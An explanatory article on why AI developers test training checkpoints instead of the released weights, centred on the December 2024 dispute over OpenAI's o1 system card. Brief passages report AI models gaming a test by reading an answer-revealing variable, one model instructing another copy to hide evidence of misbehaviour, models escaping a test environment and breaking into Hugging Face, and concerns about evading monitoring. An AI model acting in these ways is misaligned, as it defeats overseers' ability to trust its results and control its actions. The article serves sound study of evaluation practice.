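# Testing Training Checkpoints Instead of the Released AI Model

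## How a model changes between testing and release

Before releasing a new large language model, an AI developer usually tests whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. These tests often run while the model is still being trained. The testers then examine a checkpoint, or snapshot, which is a copy of the model's weights saved at some point in training. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The developer may train the model further before release, so the released weights can differ from the ones tested. This difference became the subject of a public dispute when OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024.

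### From pre-training to the product

Training runs in phases, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. In pre-training, which uses the most data, the model learns to predict text across a very large and varied collection. Many developers then add a shorter phase on more specialised material such as code and mathematics. They call it mid-training, though the term has no standard definition (*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, 2025). The model at this stage, called the base model, can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a usable one by teaching it skills, instruction following and refusals through examples and reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers).

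The training software saves checkpoints throughout. Companies mostly keep theirs private, but some open projects publish them. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 checkpoints from three stages of training the base model of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The longest stage ran for 1,413,814 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

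The finished base model is often not the last checkpoint from training. Solar Open 2 was trained on about 12 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The last 0.9 trillion included examples of reasoning and of AI agents at work, and this stage also extended the amount of text the model can take in at once to a million tokens. The developers then merged four intermediate checkpoints into the final base model, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Merging usually means averaging the weights, in which case the final model did not exist at any point during the run. The two larger OLMo 2 models covered in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) were also made by merging, using parallel runs on differently ordered data. For the smallest, the developers picked a single run, but the same study found that the published model's digital fingerprint did not match that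 run's last checkpoint.

Developers also save a model's weights during post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three post-training stages for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; direct preference optimization, which shifts it towards the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, went through four stages. OLMo 3's developers made three versions from one base model: one that reasons at length, one for conversation, and one that got reinforcement learning without any example answers. These versions are rather different from one another, and a tester who examined only the base model would not see those differences.

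During post-training, the developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, distinguishes this training from removing a dangerous ability altogether. It describes such removal as still technically elusive. A model that refuses to explain a virology protocol may therefore still be able to explain it to anyone who gets around the refusal.

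To measure the ability that refusals can hide, developers test a helpful-only version of the model, which they have trained to answer without refusing. They may have to build this version specially. As Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a developer may train for usefulness and refusal at the same time, which leaves no checkpoint without refusals. The helpful-only version is then a side branch whose weights no ordinary user will receive. Helpful-only versions also don't always work as intended. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on tests and safeguards published with the models, Anthropic noted that its helpful-only model still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks.

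Late in post-training, the developer chooses a release candidate, a checkpoint it intends to release unless testing reveals a problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of several safety-trained snapshots, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions and others on cyberattacks or working autonomously, so they could not be ranked simply from weaker to stronger. A release candidate's weights are the final weights only if they are exactly the ones released to users. If testers find a fault, the developer may train the model again, and the new weights then need testing.

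Outside testers may get their copy well before release. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September and elsewhere labels the snapshot it used "Model 3 Early". Anthropic released the model 47 days later. The developer xAI ran every test in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on a "near-final release checkpoint", but did not explain what "near" means. In its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI reported results on the final deployed checkpoint unless it stated otherwise, though it had given outside evaluators an early snapshot for tests of refusals.

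### Changes around the weights

A developer can still change a good deal about what a model does after its weights are fixed. For example, the developer can change the reasoning budget, which is how much work the model may do before it answers. Opus 4.6 has four effort settings, from low to max. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses more computing power in parallel on each question. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests in that setting because it judged the existing results to be strong proxies.

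Tools also matter, because a model with web search and a place to run code can finish tasks that the same weights could only describe. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions for every conversation, affects a model's willingness more than its ability. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Developers also put filters in front of a model, and different filters can turn one set of weights into two products. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos, with looser filters, to vetted organisations and individuals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the company kept this arrangement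 for the next version.

Compressing a model to make it cheaper to serve is a borderline case of changing the model. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with less precision, so the model takes up less memory and can run faster. It involves no further training, but the resulting weights differ slightly from the ones the developer saved.

A developer can switch a tool or a filter on and off without changing the model's weights, and measure the difference directly. More training can't be switched on and off this way, because a round aimed at one fault adjusts weights that the model's other behaviour also depends on. Filters and system prompts also protect only the developer's own service, so a thief who copies the weights gets the model without them.

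### What a test score can show

A dangerous capability test is a set of tasks that stand in for the abilities a person would need to do serious harm. As Shah and colleagues describe the usual argument, a developer tries to get the model to score highly, fails, and concludes that the model lacks the ability and needs no special safeguards. Separating safe from unsafe requires a capability threshold, the level at which, in the words of *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), "a capability becomes dangerous" and makes the threat more likely to materialise.

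Developers define their thresholds by whom a model could help and what harm could result. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. To cross CB-2, it must be able to replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind. No test measures either ability directly, so developers use scores on particular tests as stand-ins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives four such tests for the company's "High" threshold in biology. Astra passed the chosen mark on three, and OpenAI treated the model as High.

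All this concerns ability, which is distinct from propensity, or what a model tends to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) credits a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues with separating tests of the two. Safety training mainly affects propensity, so testing a helpful-only version can show what a model is able to do, but not how reliably the released model will refuse.

How much of an ability appears in a test depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and extra training to bring it out. A raw score can understate an ability if the model refuses to answer. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions and an expert mark of 80%, Astra scored 63% but declined many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, a difference of 16 questions. This adjustment is deliberately generous,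 since Astra might have got some of those 16 wrong, and OpenAI uses the result as a cautious upper limit for performance on that test. But OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound" on the model's general ability, because better prompts, more training, longer runs or different tools could bring out more.

Testing a helpful-only version also leaves the problem unsolved, because neither version's score is a reliable upper limit on the other's. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test of how coronaviruses enter cells, the ordinary version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45.

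If a test is sound, its score shows the least a model can do. OpenAI is retiring one test partly because some interim checkpoints inferred the number of correct answers from a variable whose name included "single_true". To decide on release, though, a developer needs some assurance about the most the model can do, because it wants to know that nobody will get dangerous help from the model. Shah and colleagues concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's testers did.

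Testers can find an upper limit on what a model can do by setting tasks so hard that it fails them despite the testers' real effort. This gets harder as models improve. When METR (2026) tested the earlier Claude Mythos 5, it chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit, but could not find one. It would have needed more and harder tasks. OpenAI had the same difficulty with Astra before release. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest threshold, for cyberattacks. When Astra came out on 3 September, OpenAI classed it as having reached that threshold. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that when a test finds nothing, there is a calculable ceiling on how much confidence the result can support.

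### The two directions of error

Testing a checkpoint adds a second source of doubt, because further training can change the model's score. Suppose a developer decides that any model scoring 50 or more on a test of cyberattack skills needs stronger safeguards. A checkpoint scores 44, so after further post-training the developer releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. On the same test, with the same prompts and tools, the released model scores 51. The checkpoint's score understated the danger, and the public is now using the model without the safeguards that the developer's own rule requires.

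Treating ability as points on a single scale, one can write the released model's full ability as

44 + *d* + *e*

where *d* is what later training added or took away and *e* is what the testers failed to bring out. The developer can rely on the 44 only if *d* and *e* together come to less than 6. Here *d* alone was 7. Better elicitation on the checkpoint would have reduced *e* and left *d* untouched. Repeating the test on the final weights would have caught *d*, but the 51 would still have been a minimum. When Anthropic describes the helpful-only snapshot behind its human-run biology tests of Mythos 5.1 as "earlier (but representative)", it is in effect claiming that *d* was small.

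Testing a checkpoint can also overstate the danger, as it would if the scores were reversed and the checkpoint got 51 and the released model 44. This is plausible because the Opus 4.6 snapshots were strong in different fields. A developer that tests the snapshot strongest in biology and releases another will report too high a score for biology. Overstating the danger is much safer for the public than understating it, but it can lead to strong safeguards that get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic expected the cyber filters on Fable 5.1, which it had set with a wide safety margin, to keep blocking some harmless requests.

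Propensity can also shift in either direction, and it need not move with ability. The checkpoint and the released model might both score 44 on an ability test, even though the last round of training made the released model easier to talk out of a refusal. An ordinary user might then get more harmful help than the testers could.

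## The dispute over OpenAI's o1 system card

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, after offering a preview version, o1-preview, since September. The company had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI (2024) published the *OpenAI o1 System Card* with the model.

Part of the card covers how the model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests and how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. Another part covers tests under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks. At the time, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (which includes gathering resources and improving itself) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The framework allowed OpenAI to release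 a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was Medium or below. OpenAI rated both o1 and o1-preview Medium for persuasion and weapons, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

### Lower scores than the preview

o1 was the successor to o1-preview, yet it scored lower on several of the preparedness tests.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
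| Hacking challenges, collegiate level | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 16% | 13% |
| MLE-bench | 37% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.3% | 40.9% |

In the hacking challenges, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI used more than a hundred challenges and allowed 12 attempts at each, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. MLE-bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions, and the score here is the share of competitions in which the model earned at least a bronze medal, given ten attempts. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems for the model to fix.

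On the day of the release, Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, posted that o1 was worse than the preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. Patel suspected that OpenAI had quantised the model too heavily or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon" replied that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version, which should be better than the checkpoint behind the MLE-bench scores. In another thread, Roon said the preparedness tests had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. When another user asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card, the answer was that rapid progress meant the company now had to write more of these cards, and that preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities.

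For that purpose, an older checkpoint's scores are a more serious problem than they would be in advertising, where they merely undersell the product.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted this exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and based a long criticism on it. He had first drafted a review assuming the scores were o1's, and had found some of them too low to believe. His main complaint was that OpenAI had published a weaker model's results under o1's name on the day it released o1, though the tests were meant to check o1 for dangerous capabilities before release. He also asked who, if anyone, had tested o1 pro, which uses more computing power on each question. He thought o1 itself was unlikely to deserve a High rating, but feared that the same combination of an old checkpoint and weak elicitation could one day lead OpenAI to rate a High model as Medium.

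Mowshowitz sent OpenAI his draft at about 9 a.m. on 11 December and asked which parts of the card described the released models. By the afternoon of 13 December he had received no substantive reply.

### What the original card disclosed

OpenAI had given some notice that the card was out of date, though Mowshowitz wrote as though it had given none. On page 15 of the original PDF, OpenAI described the model in the preparedness tests as "a near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning one that had already had its safety training. Earlier in the card, it warned that the production model's exact scores might "vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters and other factors. It also disclosed that METR had tested "an earlier checkpoint", and that its outside red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) had worked with various snapshots between October and early December.

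In a note in the section on persuasion, OpenAI also disclosed that the card's o1-preview results came from that model's final checkpoint, whereas its previous card had used a near-final one. So the scores OpenAI published with o1-preview in September also came from a near-final checkpoint. The December comparison was uneven because it compared a finished o1-preview with an unfinished o1. A reader who missed both the note and the sentence on page 15 would naturally conclude, as Patel did, that the released model had got worse.

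OpenAI also wrote that it had tested throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch". A sweep before launch can still use an older checkpoint, though many readers would take the phrase to mean that OpenAI had tested the final weights.

Readers could not match the results in the PDF to model versions because OpenAI labelled both the near-final checkpoint and the released model "o1" in its charts and tables. OpenAI also did not explain what had changed between the two or why the older results still held.

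### The new version and the amended card

On 17 December, before it had clarified any of this, OpenAI (2024) announced a replacement for the model in *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers*. The replacement, o1-2024-12-17, was a "new post-trained version" of the o1 it had released in ChatGPT. Developers got it first, and ChatGPT was to follow soon. OpenAI said it had improved the model's behavior in response to feedback "while maintaining the frontier capabilities we evaluated in our o1 System Card".

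Two days later, OpenAI (2024) added a section called "Scope of testing" to the web version of the card. It names two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. OpenAI had used the 5 December release for its safety tests, including those for refusals and jailbreaks, and for the multilingual and chain-of-thought tests (the latter examine the model's written reasoning). It had used the near-final checkpoint for the preparedness tests and external red teaming. A footnote excludes the 17 December version from the card, and the section does not list o1 pro.

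Readers had lacked this information for two weeks, but it does not fit some other parts of the card. In the section on chain-of-thought safety, OpenAI says it used a program to look for deception in about 100,000 prompts "with o1-preview completions", but it reports the result as the share of o1's responses that the program flagged. It also used o1-preview to test the summaries of the model's reasoning that users see. These results therefore seem to concern neither of the two named checkpoints. The line about external red teaming is also too simple, because the outside testers had used several snapshots. In the appendix, OpenAI uses a third name, "o1-redteam", for the model in one outside group's transcripts.

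The amended page differs from the PDF in other ways that OpenAI did not point out. One jailbreak test, StrongReject, measures how safe a model remains against the most effective tenth of known attack methods for each prompt. In the PDF, o1-preview scored 0.84 and o1 scored 0.72, so o1 looks worse. On the amended page, o1-preview's score is 0.66 and o1's is still 0.72, so o1 looks better. OpenAI does not explain the correction in the page's footnotes. It also rewrote the passage on safeguards. One reference has an access date of 21 December, two days after the date OpenAI gives for the new section, but the top of the page still reads "Updated: December 5, 2024".

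### Where the record corrects the critics

The amended card confirms the critics' main claim, that the preparedness scores and the risk ratings based on them came from a checkpoint OpenAI did not release. But the critics also made several errors, some overstating the problem and others understating it.

Patel's explanation cannot account for the scores that prompted it, because they came from an earlier checkpoint and could not show what OpenAI had done to the released one. He may have been closer to the truth about thinking time, since OpenAI reported on 17 December that o1 used on average 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview for a given request. The 17 December version still beat o1-preview on most of the published benchmarks, including a mathematics competition on which it scored 79.2% to o1-preview's 42.0%.

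The refusal and jailbreak results came from the released o1, but Mowshowitz assumed that they also came from an older checkpoint and hoped that the real o1 had reversed the apparent decline. On OpenAI's harder refusal test, the released o1 gave a safe answer 92% of the time, against 93.4% for o1-preview. The gap was wider in some categories, such as requests about non-violent crime, where the rate was 86.6% for o1 and 96.1% for o1-preview. Readers who suspected that OpenAI had tested the wrong model could therefore give the company too much credit by discounting a real weakness.

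Mowshowitz made the opposite mistake about METR's result, presuming that it came from the final o1. METR had found that the model did about as well on its tasks as people given two hours for each one. This was the result that worried Mowshowitz most, and he called it "rather scary". A member of METR's staff replied that METR had tested neither the released o1 nor o1 pro. METR had received an earlier checkpoint, as the system card stated, and OpenAI had then trained the model further.

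METR's result also depended heavily on the program it built around the model to let it use tools and work in steps. With a basic program, the checkpoint did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a public model from Anthropic. METR then adapted the program, for instance by having the model choose among six options at each step, and the checkpoint overtook Claude. METR still judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly. Mowshowitz concluded that a large improvement would be easy. The METR reply was more cautious. METR had defined spurious failures broadly, and in its work with previous models, roughly half of such problems could be fixed with a small effort. On those figures, a small effort would have removed the immediate cause of about a third of the failures.

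The AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom had also tested o1 before its release. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes an "early version" that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public model. This version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, and made no claims about other versions of o1. Yet the report also describes its subject as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", so a reader who saw only that line would think the institutes had tested the released weights.

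Their findings were mixed. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary released on 18 December, reports that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges in the American tests, against 35% for the best of the comparison models, which included o1-preview. In the British software engineering tasks, o1 succeeded 50% of the time and the best comparison model 67%. One British hacking result differs between the summary and the technical report. For tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", both give the best comparison model a success rate of 46%, but o1's rate is 36% in the summary and 46% in the technical report.

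### Instruction following as a defence

OpenAI wrote in the amended card that it had "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable" to the changed model. It reasoned that the base model had stayed the same and that the later training had brought only incremental improvements, including better format and instruction following.

The first reason has some merit. A little extra training in how to lay out an answer is unlikely to teach a model much virology it didn't already know. An older checkpoint with the same base model is therefore probably a fair substitute in tests that mainly measure knowledge. But sharing a base model isn't enough to show that the older checkpoint's results apply to the released model, because o1's way of reasoning came from later training.

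The second reason is much weaker, at least for tests in which the model has to act. The original card said that o1 trailed o1-preview on the hacking challenges "largely due to better instruction-following of o1-preview", and the amended card includes both this explanation and the second reason. By OpenAI's account, then, poor instruction following had lowered o1's hacking scores, and the company improved instruction following before release. The released model should therefore have scored higher than the version tested for the card. OpenAI could still reasonably believe that the increase would not affect the rating, but it published no new hacking score to support that belief.

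The American institute's result suggests that the checkpoint's underlying skill was greater than OpenAI's score implied. An early version of o1, working in a program adapted to its formatting errors, scored higher than o1-preview on one set of hacking challenges, while OpenAI's near-final version scored lower than o1-preview on another. The results do not contradict each other, because the challenges and programs were different. Still, METR and the institutes found that the versions they tested had trouble with tools, and METR's scores rose significantly once it worked around the problem.

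In the sum from the previous section, 44 + *d* + *e*, the late training may therefore have added little to the model's full ability. It may instead have turned some of *e*, the ability testers had failed to bring out, into ability anyone could use with an ordinary prompt. OpenAI's defence would then be right about the model's full ability, but the published scores would still understate what ordinary users could get from it with little effort, which matters for misuse.

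SWE-bench Verified is the only preparedness test in the card for which OpenAI soon published a clearly higher o1 score. The near-final checkpoint scored 40.9%, and the 17 December version scored 48.9%. The 31 January 2025 system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, gives o1 48% (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI obtained that figure with Agentless, the program it also used for the o1 card, on a fixed set of 477 of the 500 tasks. The 23 omitted tasks cannot explain the increase, because even if the checkpoint had been tested on all 500 and had failed all 23, it would have scored only 42.9% on the rest.

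Both of the higher scores belong to a model newer than the one released on 5 December. This is explicit in the announcement of 17 December. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI explains that it took comparison figures for models in use from their latest versions, which for o1 presumably meant the December update. OpenAI did not publish a SWE-bench score for the 5 December release, so the published figures do not show how much of the eight-point difference came from training between the near-final checkpoint and that release, and how much from training in the 12 days after it. The figures support Roon's claim that the released model was better than the tested one, but do not prove it.

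OpenAI's own software engineering figures also fit poorly with its statement that the new version was "maintaining" the capabilities in the card, because they point to an improvement. The statement assures customers that the model has not got worse, but for a safety rating OpenAI needed to show that the model had not become much more capable.

### Whether a risk rating would have changed

Testing the released o1 instead of a checkpoint would probably not have changed its cybersecurity rating of Low. OpenAI rated o1-preview Low when it solved 25% of the collegiate challenges and 16% of the professional ones, and rated o3-mini Low with 21% on each. (It does not use the high-school set for ratings.) The checkpoint scored lower than o1-preview, but the released o1 could have matched o1-preview and still been rated Low. It would have had to score considerably higher than o1-preview to put the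 rating in doubt.

The weapons rating of Medium also looks fairly secure, since only a High would have changed it. Experts in chemistry and biosecurity worked through 34 scenarios with a version of o1 without safety training, and rated 22 of them Medium, 12 Low and none High. Better formatting would probably not have helped the model design a new weapon. Medium seems right for persuasion too, though the evidence is less consistent. In the o1 card, people preferred political messages from the version without safety training to GPT-4o's 47.1% of the time. In the o3-mini card, o1 won 53.3% of such comparisons, possibly against a newer GPT-4o. In both cards, though, OpenAI placed o1's arguments within the top 80–90th percentile of human ones, below the 95th percentile that it treats as clearly superhuman.

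Autonomy is the category in which a different rating is plausible. OpenAI rated o1 Low, but eight weeks later it made o3-mini its first model to reach Medium, citing performance on SWE-bench Verified as a particular reason. o3-mini scored 61% with OpenAI's internal tools for editing files and finding errors, though that result also came from a non-final checkpoint. With Agentless it scored 39%, nine points below the newer o1. OpenAI did not publish a score for o1 with the internal tools. It said in the o1 card that it used Agentless because o1 did not support code execution or file editing at the time, but the 17 December version could call outside functions. If OpenAI had tested that version with the better tools, it might well have found the kind of performance that earned o3-mini its Medium rating.

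This is a guess from one benchmark, and OpenAI's advisory group considered several. It also concerns the 17 December version, so the case is weaker still for the 5 December release. A Medium rating for autonomy would not have stopped the release anyway, because o1 was already rated Medium overall and the framework allowed OpenAI to release models at that level.

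## Why developers test before training is finished

Developers have good reason to test a model before its training ends, because some tests take longer than a company is likely to wait once training is done, and some results are of little use unless they arrive early. Roon, the OpenAI employee who explained o1's outdated scores, attributed them largely to workload, which is a weaker reason for testing early.

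### Studies with human participants

An uplift study is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. The organisers give one group the model and another group only ordinary resources such as web search, then compare their performance. Recruiting people, running the sessions and grading the results can take weeks or months, so a study meant to inform the release has to start on an early checkpoint, as Anthropic's human-run biology tests of Mythos 5.1 did.

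Some of the human work can be done without the model. OpenAI compares Astra's biology scores with those of experts, including 19 scientists with doctorates who answered one set of questions about laboratory protocols and 12 who answered another. A developer can collect expert scores once and reuse them for several models. Only the sessions in which people work with the model have to wait until its weights are available.

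Even if developers start testing early, they may not have enough time. For Astra, OpenAI drew on previous laboratory uplift studies and said that new studies might change its decision to treat Astra as High in biology. The previous studies presumably used older models, which are worse substitutes for the released weights than a late checkpoint would be.

The time a slow study takes justifies running that study on a checkpoint, but not other tests. It doesn't explain why OpenAI used an old checkpoint for o1's hacking challenges, which a computer can grade.

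### Time for outside evaluators

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had also promised to test models by training them further to bring out dangerous abilities, but had done this only with older, weaker models. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems at OpenAI, answered that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automation saved time.

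In the same report, a former technical employee of OpenAI called checkpoint testing bad practice, the best-known criticism of it from inside the industry. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may often be true, but as the o1 dispute showed, two versions can share a base model and still differ in how well they follow instructions or use tools. If the remaining changes are small, a developer could easily confirm this by repeating the automated tests on the final weights.

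Published access periods are more mixed than "six months to days" suggests. The table draws mainly on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen made with an AI model and spot-checked. It leaves out the many tests whose length nobody has published.

| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
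| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks of work, from four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints |
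| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days, on a near-final version |

METR had more time with o3 than the newspaper's "days" suggests, so the shortest periods must have applied to other testers, but METR still found the time short. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had used only simple programs around the model and expected higher scores with more effort. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, credited greater access, along with better methods, for making the GPT-5 tests "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models".

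METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 28 days before the release. If the release date is fixed, evaluators can get more time only by starting on an earlier version. Some evaluators have tested an earlier version and still had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. It had three days to test Astra and warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because time was limited and partly because the model so often reasoned that it was being tested.

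METR's record on the newest models is patchy. It had its early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 weeks before the release. METR (2026) says that OpenAI provided the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a helpful-only version, but doesn't say how long it had them. The list of model reports on METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* goes up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and includes no report on Astra.

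### Early warning and time to build safeguards

A developer also tests during training to learn that a dangerous ability is coming. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a simple mathematical model of this alarm. They put danger on a single scale, on which the AI model's true level is *y* and the threshold is *T*. Tests can miss an ability the model has, but never detect one it lacks. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity *k*, the chance of detecting that the model has crossed the threshold is

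1 − exp(−*k*(*y* − *T*))

When the model crosses the threshold, *y* equals *T* and the chance is zero. With *k* at 0.5, the chance is 39% when the model is one unit past the threshold and 86% at four units. The alarm therefore tends to go off late, and gaps between tests delay it further. A developer can compensate by setting the alarm below the level it fears and by testing repeatedly as the model improves.

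The formula also gives a reason not to treat a reassuring early result as clearance for the finished model. If an early checkpoint has less of the ability than the finished model, the tests are less likely to detect it. However, real abilities don't lie on one scale, and nobody knows *k* for real tests.

Early warning is valuable mainly because safeguards take time to build, and some depend on the particular model. For example, OpenAI protects Astra partly with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of harmful output, and it has to train and tune these separately for each model. Engineers therefore need some version of the model well before release, and they should check the classifiers again if later training changes the weights.

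### Use inside the company

Employees often use a new model long before the public does. They may give it access to code, computing power and internal systems, so a dangerous or unreliable model can do damage without reaching a customer. METR says the incidents OpenAI reported from its internal use of Sol included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR also says a traditional test before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade the company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

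OpenAI now requires models of Astra's class to pass alignment tests, which look for unauthorised or deceptive behaviour, before staff may use them as coding agents. It restricts access at first even to models that pass.

Internal use is probably the strongest reason for early testing, because the checkpoint is the model that staff actually use. If they use a version in June, testing the customer version in August is two months too late for them. Developers still need to decide separately whether to clear the August version for the public.

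### The August 2026 pause on Astra

Early test results can change how a developer uses and secures a model, as they did with OpenAI's Astra. On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. At the same time, it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and tighter protection of the weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

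Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. The August tests led to the restrictions on internal work and at least part of the delay to the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ties a two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's, to a July incident in which other OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also held back a larger reinforcement learning run until 28 August, but that run was for future versions of Astra.

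OpenAI doesn't identify the checkpoint behind the August warning in any of these three posts, so the weights tested in early August may or may not have been the ones released. It described the evaluations as preliminary and kept testing over the following weeks. Its later evidence includes an attack on a widely used browser. Astra broke out of a test build after 29 hours, then out of the official version, which had stronger protections, after 12 more. On 1 September, two days before Astra came out, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Training had ended by then, because the post includes results from a test that OpenAI says it built after Astra's training was complete.

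This hardly mattered for the August decision. The early version might have been able to break into well-defended systems, and that was reason enough to restrict it, regardless of what later training changed. If the result had been reassuring, OpenAI would have needed to know much more about how the checkpoint differed from the release.

Early testing also has a drawback. The July break-in happened during a test of hacking skills, which shows that a developer testing a powerful model before its safeguards are ready has to contain the test itself.

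### An eight-week schedule

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on day 56. Post-training ends on day 42, and the developer keeps the last three days for the decision and the paperwork. That leaves 11 days, from day 43 to day 53, to test the final weights.

| Work | Days needed | Latest day the weights can be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Automated ability tests | 4 | 49 |
| The same tests on a helpful-only version, which takes 3 days to train | 7 | 46 |
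| Attacks on the refusals by human testers | 10 | 43 |
| Outside evaluation | 21 | 32 |
| Uplift study, after recruitment | 35 | 18 |
| Helpful-only tests, then a new filter if they go badly | 35 | 18 |

There is time for the first three jobs after day 42 if they run at the same time. The outside evaluators must use a checkpoint at least ten days older than the final weights, and the uplift study must use one at least 24 days older. If the developer wants time to build a filter, it must also test a checkpoint from day 18 or earlier.

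The plan leaves almost no time to fix a serious fault and retest. If the human testers find one on day 50 and the developer spends two days retraining the model, only one day is left to test the new weights, and even the automated tests take four. The developer must then postpone the release or rely on results from weights it no longer intends to release.

### Whether the release could wait

All these deadlines follow from the release date, day 56, which the developer chose. Releasing on day 66 would let the outside evaluators test the final weights, and releasing on day 80 would also leave time for the uplift study or a new filter. On this view, the developer tests an old checkpoint because it prefers to launch earlier, and calling that a technical necessity is misleading.

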